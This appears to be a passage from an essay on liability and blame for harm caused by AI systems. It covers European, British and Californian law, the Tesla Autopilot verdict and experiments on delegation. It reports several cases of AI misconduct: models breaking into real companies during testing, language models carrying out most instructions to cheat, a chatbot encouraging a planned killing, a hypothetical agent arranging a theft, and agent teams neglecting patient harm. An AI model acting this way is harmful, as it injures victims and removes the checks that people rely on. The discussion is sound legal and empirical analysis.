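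The directive also deals with the problem of many hands, at least where money is concerned. If the software company and the tyre company are both liable for the crash, she can claim the whole £300,000 from either and leave the two companies to settle their shares between themselves. A court may reduce the payment if she was partly at fault, but not because a third party was also at fault.

These rules exclude many losses because they protect only individuals and cover only death, injury, and damage to property or data that the victim does not use purely for work. The executive whom Matthias's lift stranded on the 34th floor lost money but was not hurt, so he would get nothing. The companies that the AI models broke into would also get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone,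 but not if it loses a customer's money.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The patient who died because learning lifts spread an infection is a harder case. Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is harder to prove than ordinary care, because the defence fails if a relevant study existed, even if the manufacturer had never heard of it. The manufacturer must also keep up with new research for as long as it controls the product.

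Much will depend on how courts describe the defect. A court could define it as the lifts' waiting with their doors open near an isolation ward, which perhaps nobody could have discovered, or as their ability to learn behaviour that no one had checked, which the manufacturer knew about from the start. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether a responsible person must foresee the particular harm or only the general kind.

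Member states can also exclude the defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to do so, while Germany is keeping it for most products. So if the lifts were defective through no fault of the manufacturer, a family could receive compensation for a death in Helsinki but would get nothing under these rules in Munich.

People generally cannot sue a private company on the basis of a directive alone, so victims also depend on each country to pass its own version of the rules by 9 December. In about August 2026, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. The German parliament's lower house passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government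 had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The new rules help the pedestrian against the manufacturer, but not against a haulage company that ran its lorry in fog after the manufacturer had advised against it. To claim against the company, she would normally have to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm.

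The Commission approved withdrawing the proposal in July 2025, and its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made this official in October. A year later, members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the decision. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the reluctance of national governments and said existing laws already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that fines under the act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

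Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while the centre-right thinks there is already too much regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The comparison slightly understates what existing law covers, since an AI product that injures someone at home will soon come under the same rules as the charger. But she also wants the law to cover testing and development, where there is a real gap. The AI models that broke into real companies were being tested, and their victims were businesses. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

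### Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each car that the government authorises as self-driving to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the car prompts them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

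Suppose such a car drives through a red light and injures a cyclist while the person in the driver's seat is reading a newspaper. Under a 2018 act, the car's insurer must compensate the cyclist and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The person in the driver's seat has committed no driving offence. Regulators can fine the authorised entity or withdraw the car's authorisation. No one is guilty of dangerous driving, although a human who drove that way might be. Parliament created this gap in the criminal law deliberately, because it would be unfair to prosecute someone for trusting a car that the government had approved. The immunity would not protect someone like Vasquez, who was a safety driver in an unapproved test car.

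In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so drivers probably cannot rely on the immunity yet.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In civil cases, this rules out the excuse that Sparrow offered to programmers whose weapon chose its own target. Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the excuse Matthias had in mind, and they can present evidence about causation and other people's fault. AB 316 therefore doesn't impose strict liability, and a careful company may still owe no damages.

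### A jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026) and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims separately, and they took Tesla to court in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Parameter reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which leaves 67% for McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums imply that the jury put the full losses at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages,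 which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The percentages divide the damages and need not measure blame. If Zimmerman is right that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it, McGee and Tesla could both be fully to blame for the death, but they would still pay the damages only once. Under the new European rules, victims with a valid claim could instead recover the whole $129 million from the manufacturer, because the driver's carelessness would not reduce what it owed them.

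The punitive damages are a better guide to what the jury thought of Tesla, because they required a finding of serious fault. Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver's actions. According to Autoblog, the jury decided that Tesla's design and release of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. McGee had neglected the road, as Vasquez had in Tempe, but in McGee's case a court also judged the company.

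In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had also complained that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief in July objecting that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

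The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site. If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. If it used the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million, which is more than the punitive damages awarded, so the total would not change.

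### A theft without a thief

Punishment is harder to separate from fault than compensation is. For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended the harm or was reckless, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is enough for some crimes, including negligent homicide, the original charge against Vasquez.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents could soon organise crimes for which no human is guilty. An agent with access to a credit card can hire people through websites such as Fiverr and Upwork, or through RentAHuman, which exists for this purpose. In February 2026 an agent used RentAHuman to advertise for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

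Suppose a florist asks an AI agent to buy her a used van for £3,000. The agent finds one parked in Leeds and pays a driver £100 to collect it, telling him it already belongs to the florist. The van belongs to a plumber, whom nobody has paid. In England, theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently. The driver thinks he is delivering the florist's van, and the florist thinks the agent has bought it, so neither is dishonest. A human assistant who arranged this would be guilty of theft, because the law treats a person who commits a crime through someone unaware of it as having committed it personally. But the law does not recognise the agent as a person with a guilty mind.

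This gap in criminal law would pass Himmelreich's test, but it isn't necessarily a gap in moral responsibility. Krook largely accepts Matthias's view that developers cannot be responsible for behaviour they cannot predict, but the developer of this agent may well have known that it took shortcuts and released it anyway. That could make the developer negligent, though negligence does not amount to theft. The florist may also be at fault if the agent had already brought her a stolen bicycle.

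Krook also considers an agent that encourages a human to commit a crime, using the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to kill the Queen with a crossbow in 2021. When Chail told a chatbot about his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." A human who said this could have been guilty of encouraging the crime, since an English court has held that even a few words can be enough. But Chail himself was guilty, so there was someone to punish. The florist's van is a better example for Krook's argument because no human is guilty.

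Krook would close such gaps by punishing users and hired workers without proof of fault when the risk is common knowledge. He would also create separate offences for people who deliberately get round an AI's safeguards, and hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public. Punishing people for getting round safeguards seems fair because they chose to do it. Convicting the driver would be much less fair if he had asked sensible questions and believed a convincing answer. As with a commander who signs for a weapon's future crimes, the conviction would give the victim someone to blame without showing that the driver deserved it.

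A narrower approach is to punish what people do before the harm happens. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a company can commit a crime by giving false safety information about its cars or withholding it. Prosecutors then have to prove only that the company misled the people who were supposed to check its cars, not that anyone intended a crash.

### Suing the machine

The plumber might also want to sue the agent itself. Companies can already own property, make contracts and appear in court, and some people want to give AI systems a similar legal personality. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI system might be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. This approach does not depend on whether the system is conscious or rational.

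The paper's model is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides in another country behind a chain of companies, so courts let victims sue the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to pay, a court can have the ship seized and sold. Similarly, if an AI agent funds itself and is still running after its owner is gone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

This would be useful for an ownerless agent with money, but it would not guarantee full compensation. If the agent has £40,000 and causes £300,000 of damage, the victim is still £260,000 short unless the law required the agent to carry insurance.

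The main objection is that makers could use the machine's legal personality to avoid paying damages. The lorry manufacturer could register each lorry's software as a separate legal person with £10,000 in the bank. After the crash in fog, it could tell the pedestrian to sue the software, leaving £290,000 of her damages unpaid. Seizing a ship hurts its owner, who loses valuable property, but legal personality for the lorry's software could protect the manufacturer by putting its money out of the pedestrian's reach.

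Supporters can reply that the machine could be liable alongside its makers, or only when no owner can be found. Either change would remove most of the danger, but also most of the need for the proposal, because a victim who can sue a solvent manufacturer has little reason to sue its software. For agents with no owner, an insurance fund could pay victims just as well, and no one would have to decide whether the agent is a person.

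Legal personality would do even less for criminal law. Krook considers holding AI agents themselves responsible for crimes and finds this impractical. A court could delete the agent that arranged for the florist's van to stop it from stealing another one, but this wouldn't be punishment unless the agent could understand what it had done.

### After the victim is paid

Legislators can guarantee compensation for almost any harm if they are willing to make someone pay for it. They could abolish the development risk defence, require every manufacturer to insure, and create a fund for victims who have nobody to sue. But paying is not evidence of wrongdoing, since an insurer can owe an injured pedestrian £300,000 without having done anything to cause her injury.

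Some people think nothing important is then missing. If the lorry's risk was acceptable and the pedestrian has her money, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the crash an accident and ask for nothing more. Many people already accept this when insurance pays for storm damage to a house. A trial can even make things worse, since it delays the payment and encourages everyone involved to say as little as possible. *Benavides* offers a little support for this view. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, so the victims might have accepted money without a verdict, though perhaps only because they were afraid of losing.

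Others think compensation meets only one of the victim's claims. She may still want the punishment that Danaher expects victims to look for, or the explanation that Kiener thinks they are owed. No-fault rules can make an explanation less likely. If the insurer pays within a month, the pedestrian never needs to ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose its test results, and she may never learn why the lorry sped up. After Uber's quick settlement in Tempe, the public learned what had happened only because a separate agency investigated.

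The second view is stronger when the payment can hide a fault. A company that can afford £300,000 for each crash may prefer paying to finding out what its engineers did wrong, and can then keep treating the victims as an expense. The British act partly guards against this by providing for inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, whether or not anyone has sued. But the inspectors' job is to prevent further harm, not to decide who was to blame.

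## What experiments show about blame and delegation

Danaher predicts that people will want to punish someone when a robot does harm. This is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. Their experiments examine whom people blame when a machine does harm and whether people behave differently when they can hand a task to a machine.

Neither answer can settle who deserves blame. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has a good excuse even if nine in ten people blame her. But jurors and voters act on their own sense of who is at fault, and companies take precautions partly because of the blame they expect. Da Silva's definition of a gap also relies on intuitions, and philosophers usually consult only their own intuitions.

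### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked Americans to read stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, roughly as in Tempe. Participants rated each driver on a 100-point scale.

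When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver much more, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the person more, but how much more varied widely.

| Study | Participants | Extra points of blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
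| 3. Dilemmas (hit one pedestrian or five) | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The best sample produced the smallest difference, 2.6 points out of 100. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would hardly matter to a driver in court.

In the first study, a machine that was driving was rated about 68 points when another machine was supervising it, but only 57 when the supervisor was a person, although the car did the same thing in both cases. People therefore seem to blame the machine and its maker less when a person is at fault. This is part of what Elish means by a moral crumple zone, except that the person in these stories could have prevented the death.

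Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore let manufacturers off too lightly. The jury in *Benavides* put most of the fault on the driver but also awarded punitive damages against Tesla. Those jurors had heard evidence about how Tesla designed and released Autopilot, while participants in the experiments read only short stories without that kind of evidence.

Three newer studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine, and did not favour machines. Blaming one more also led people to blame the other less. Zimmerman's view of shared responsibility implies that this is a mistake. But if people do divide blame up in this way, they will blame a manufacturer less when the driver was careless.

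*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) comes closer to testing Elish's idea, in two online experiments with 780 participants. In the scenario they judged, an AI system wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Ratings were much the same whether the nurse had to approve each decision or only watched and stepped in when necessary. Lawyers and engineers take this distinction seriously. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed clearly only when the system ran without any human oversight. The nurse's ratings changed most, presumably because she could no longer intervene.

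The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, though the effect was modest, accounting for 2% or 3% of the variation in ratings. But participants blamed the nurse just as much in both cases, which does not fit the idea that people divide up a fixed amount of blame. The same may be true for operators like Dan, who had one second to stop his lorry. If people learn that his employer gave him a badly designed system, they may blame the employer more without blaming him any less.

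### A war crime in three countries

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) turned Sparrow's example into an experiment. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. About half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods. The rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

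Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than Woods, and held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. The table gives each difference in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually called medium and 0.8 large.

| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot by | General more responsible for sending AI by |
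|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

These participants did not "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had written that people typically do. Their average rating of the AI pilot was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan.

Kneer and Christen then averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, and found no significant difference between the two versions. If people had perceived a responsibility gap, the average should have fallen when the pilot was an AI. Instead, some of the responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general, while the AI kept a good deal of it. But only about 150 people read each version, so the study could have missed a small drop.

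The ratings of the general may not be evidence against responsibility gaps, because the story, as Kneer and Christen describe it, leaves out most of what philosophers argue about. It does not mention whether the general had tested the weapon or knew how often it attacked the wrong people. Participants who blamed him may have assumed that he was careless, in which case everyone agrees that there is no gap. To find out what people think about the forty soldiers, researchers would have to tell participants that everyone had taken every reasonable precaution.

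In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), the philosopher Hyungrae Noh analysed other researchers' psychological experiments and concluded that people treat some AI systems as moral agents even when they do not think the systems are conscious or have free will. People also assign some responsibility to the users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they do not think they did anything wrong. A survey of fire service staff, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), cites a finding that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash by an autonomous vehicle than for one by a human driver.

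Noh thinks these habits match a theory on which we should treat certain AI systems as moral agents because doing so benefits the people those systems affect. EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* presents Noh's later work as an argument that humans and AI should share responsibility for the harm. People already divide responsibility this way, which suggests that such a rule would be popular, but not that it would be fair. Its fairness depends on what people mean when they call an innocent programmer responsible. If they mean that she owes the victim an explanation, they agree with Kiener, but if they mean that she deserves blame, they are blaming someone who did nothing wrong.

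### What people mean by "responsible"

Most questionnaires cannot distinguish these meanings of "responsible." Longin et al. (2023) studied AI assistants that help people drive. Participants rated the assistants as responsible but still regarded them mainly as tools, according to a journalist's report on the study (Dolan, 2023). The participants may have meant only that the assistant was part of the cause, as one might say that a cheap ladder was responsible for a fall.

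Awad and colleagues raise the same problem about their own results. People can say a forest fire is to blame for driving families from their homes without thinking anyone should punish the fire. Participants also gave the car and the company that made it similar ratings, so some of those who blamed the car may have had the company in mind. Awad and colleagues also combined ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death in their main analysis of the first three studies, although these are different things.

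Kneer and Christen separated causal from moral responsibility more carefully, by asking about the first just before the second for each party. The answers differed, so participants who called the AI morally responsible probably meant more than that it dropped the bomb. But "morally responsible" could still mean several things, so it would be more informative to ask separately whether each party deserves punishment, should explain itself, should pay compensation and should prevent similar deaths. Someone might think that a careful programmer doesn't deserve punishment but should do the other three, and a single rating from 1 to 7 would not show that.

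The findings also call for caution because a reader of a short story knows who made which mistake, whereas investigators took twenty months to publish that information after the Tempe crash. Many participants were people who fill in online surveys for small payments, and most lived in rich countries. Some studies used better samples. For example, *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,653 Germans about doctors who made a diagnosis with help from either an AI or a human colleague. But a better sample does not help if respondents understand the question differently.

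### Whether people look for someone to punish

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* explains that Danaher expects people to want retribution but find nobody suitable to punish. A survey can test whether people want to punish somebody and whom they choose, but not whether that person is suitable.

Kneer and Christen regard their results as support for Danaher, but they did not ask about punishment, and someone can think that a general is responsible for a massacre without wanting him in prison. Their results also suggest that people have little trouble finding a target for blame, since they blame the general and, to some extent, the machine.

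In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment with real money. They gave 149 people ten logic puzzles in a laboratory at a German university. Each participant then chose whether to submit their own answers or delegate the task. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A third person received extra money only if a randomly chosen answer was correct. That person could also raise or cut the first participant's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the participant had delegated and how it turned out.

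After a failure, the results were as follows:

- People who could delegate to a machine received an average of 8.53 units if they had used their own answers and 12.96 if they had used the machine's.
- People who could delegate to another person received 7.29 units if they had used their own answers and 8.26 if they had used the other person's.

The 4.43 units that people gained by blaming a machine were worth about 44 cents. This was the only statistically significant difference, and only narrowly so (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues' conclusion depends on the advantage of delegating to a machine being reliably larger than the advantage of delegating to a person, but they did not report whether it was. "Punishment" is also a strong word here, because on average people gave a bonus even to those who had failed them.

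The experiment is therefore weak evidence that machines help people escape punishment, and it gives Danaher little support. The people who lost money could not punish the algorithm, but they did not take this out on whoever had chosen it. Similarly, participants in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* were about as generous when someone had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had taken over at random. But losing a few euros in a laboratory is much less serious than losing a child. Feier and colleagues note that after Elaine Herzberg's death, people in Arizona attacked self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. That looks more like the misdirected anger Danaher worries about, although some of the attackers may just have objected to companies testing cars on their streets.

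The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on delegation. The general got more blame for sending a machine than for sending a man, while the German students, if anything, judged people less harshly for relying on a machine. The difference may lie in what the human delegate did. Woods was an adult who chose to commit a war crime, so he took much of the responsibility away from the general. A student who gets a puzzle wrong has done nothing bad, so he takes none away from the person who relied on him.

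### Cheating through a machine

Participants did not take much advantage of this leniency. In the German experiment, 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who thought they had done badly at the puzzles were the most likely to delegate.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a stronger temptation. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents whatever the die had shown. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to one of four methods, in which they either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

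| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Typed in each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 participants, everyone except those assigned to report in person could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice delegated, and they were about as dishonest as the people who delegated in the first study. The first study assigned the methods at random, so its results cannot be due to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

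The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would have landed there 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers looked instead at the size of the reported rolls, so the way they counted honesty cannot fully explain those results.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the lie. Someone writing rules has to type that a two should become a six, but someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. This matters for the argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does if nobody could predict it. A participant who chose "maximize profit" could not predict what the program would report for the fourth roll, but could easily foresee that it would misreport rolls. Not knowing the details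 is no excuse here, since the participant benefited from not knowing and could have chosen accuracy. Some apparent gaps may therefore exist because people prefer to give vague instructions.

In later experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for a language model. When the task was reporting die rolls, they were not significantly more likely to request cheating from the model than from the person. When the task was declaring income for tax, they asked the model to declare 83% on average and the person 85%. Human assistants obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models obeyed about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and about 95% in the die task. So even if people are no more willing to give a dishonest order to a machine, more of those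 orders will be carried out. Delegating to a machine can remove the check provided by a human assistant, who can refuse or share the blame for obeying.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are now old, and newer models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the end of the user's instructions worked better than general reminders about honesty.

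Delegating does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more cooperative in a type of game where a group loses money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Choosing a program to act for you may encourage you to plan ahead, which helps in that game, whereas in the die experiment planning mostly made it easier to cheat.

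### Naming someone to check

Dividing a task among several agents can also change how carefully anyone does it. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when people hold back in a group but would have acted alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern among AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It was impossible to meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept.

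In the ordinary team, a manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the job. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. The teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, the gap was about 24 points, but only 4 after the researchers accounted for these three differences.

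That calculation suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but does not prove this, because the researchers did not randomly assign which teams ran tests. They also used another AI model to read the transcripts and told it beforehand how each program had performed. The model had to support every judgement with a quotation, but being told that patients would have died may still have affected what it looked for.

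In the sepsis task, the most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Naming a lead without written requirements helped with some models but not others. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having them review each other's work. A lead and written requirements together also worked best when teams built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, although diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

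This supports giving a particular person the duty to check the whole system, as long as that person can also change it. Dan had the duty to stop the lorry but not enough time, and the tester who reported the problem with fog could not delay the release. The same evidence suggests a problem with Kiener's view that very many people are answerable for an automated lorry. They may all be answerable after a crash, but telling all of them in advance that safety is their job may not get anyone to test the lorry in fog.

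There are good reasons to doubt that people would behave the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and note that developers train such agents to follow instructions closely and not to take on work outside their task. A programmer agent that ignores a fault in another agent's code may be acting as it was trained to. A human engineer may keep quiet because she is afraid of annoying her boss, or because she assumes that a colleague has already reported the fault. Naming a safety lead would not make her less afraid, and might make her more likely to assume that someone else has reported it.

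A human safety lead also risks her career. If the company's directors overrule her and the lorry then hits someone, they have an obvious person to blame, and she may know this when she accepts the job. She would have good reason to ask for the power to stop a launch and to record every time she used it.
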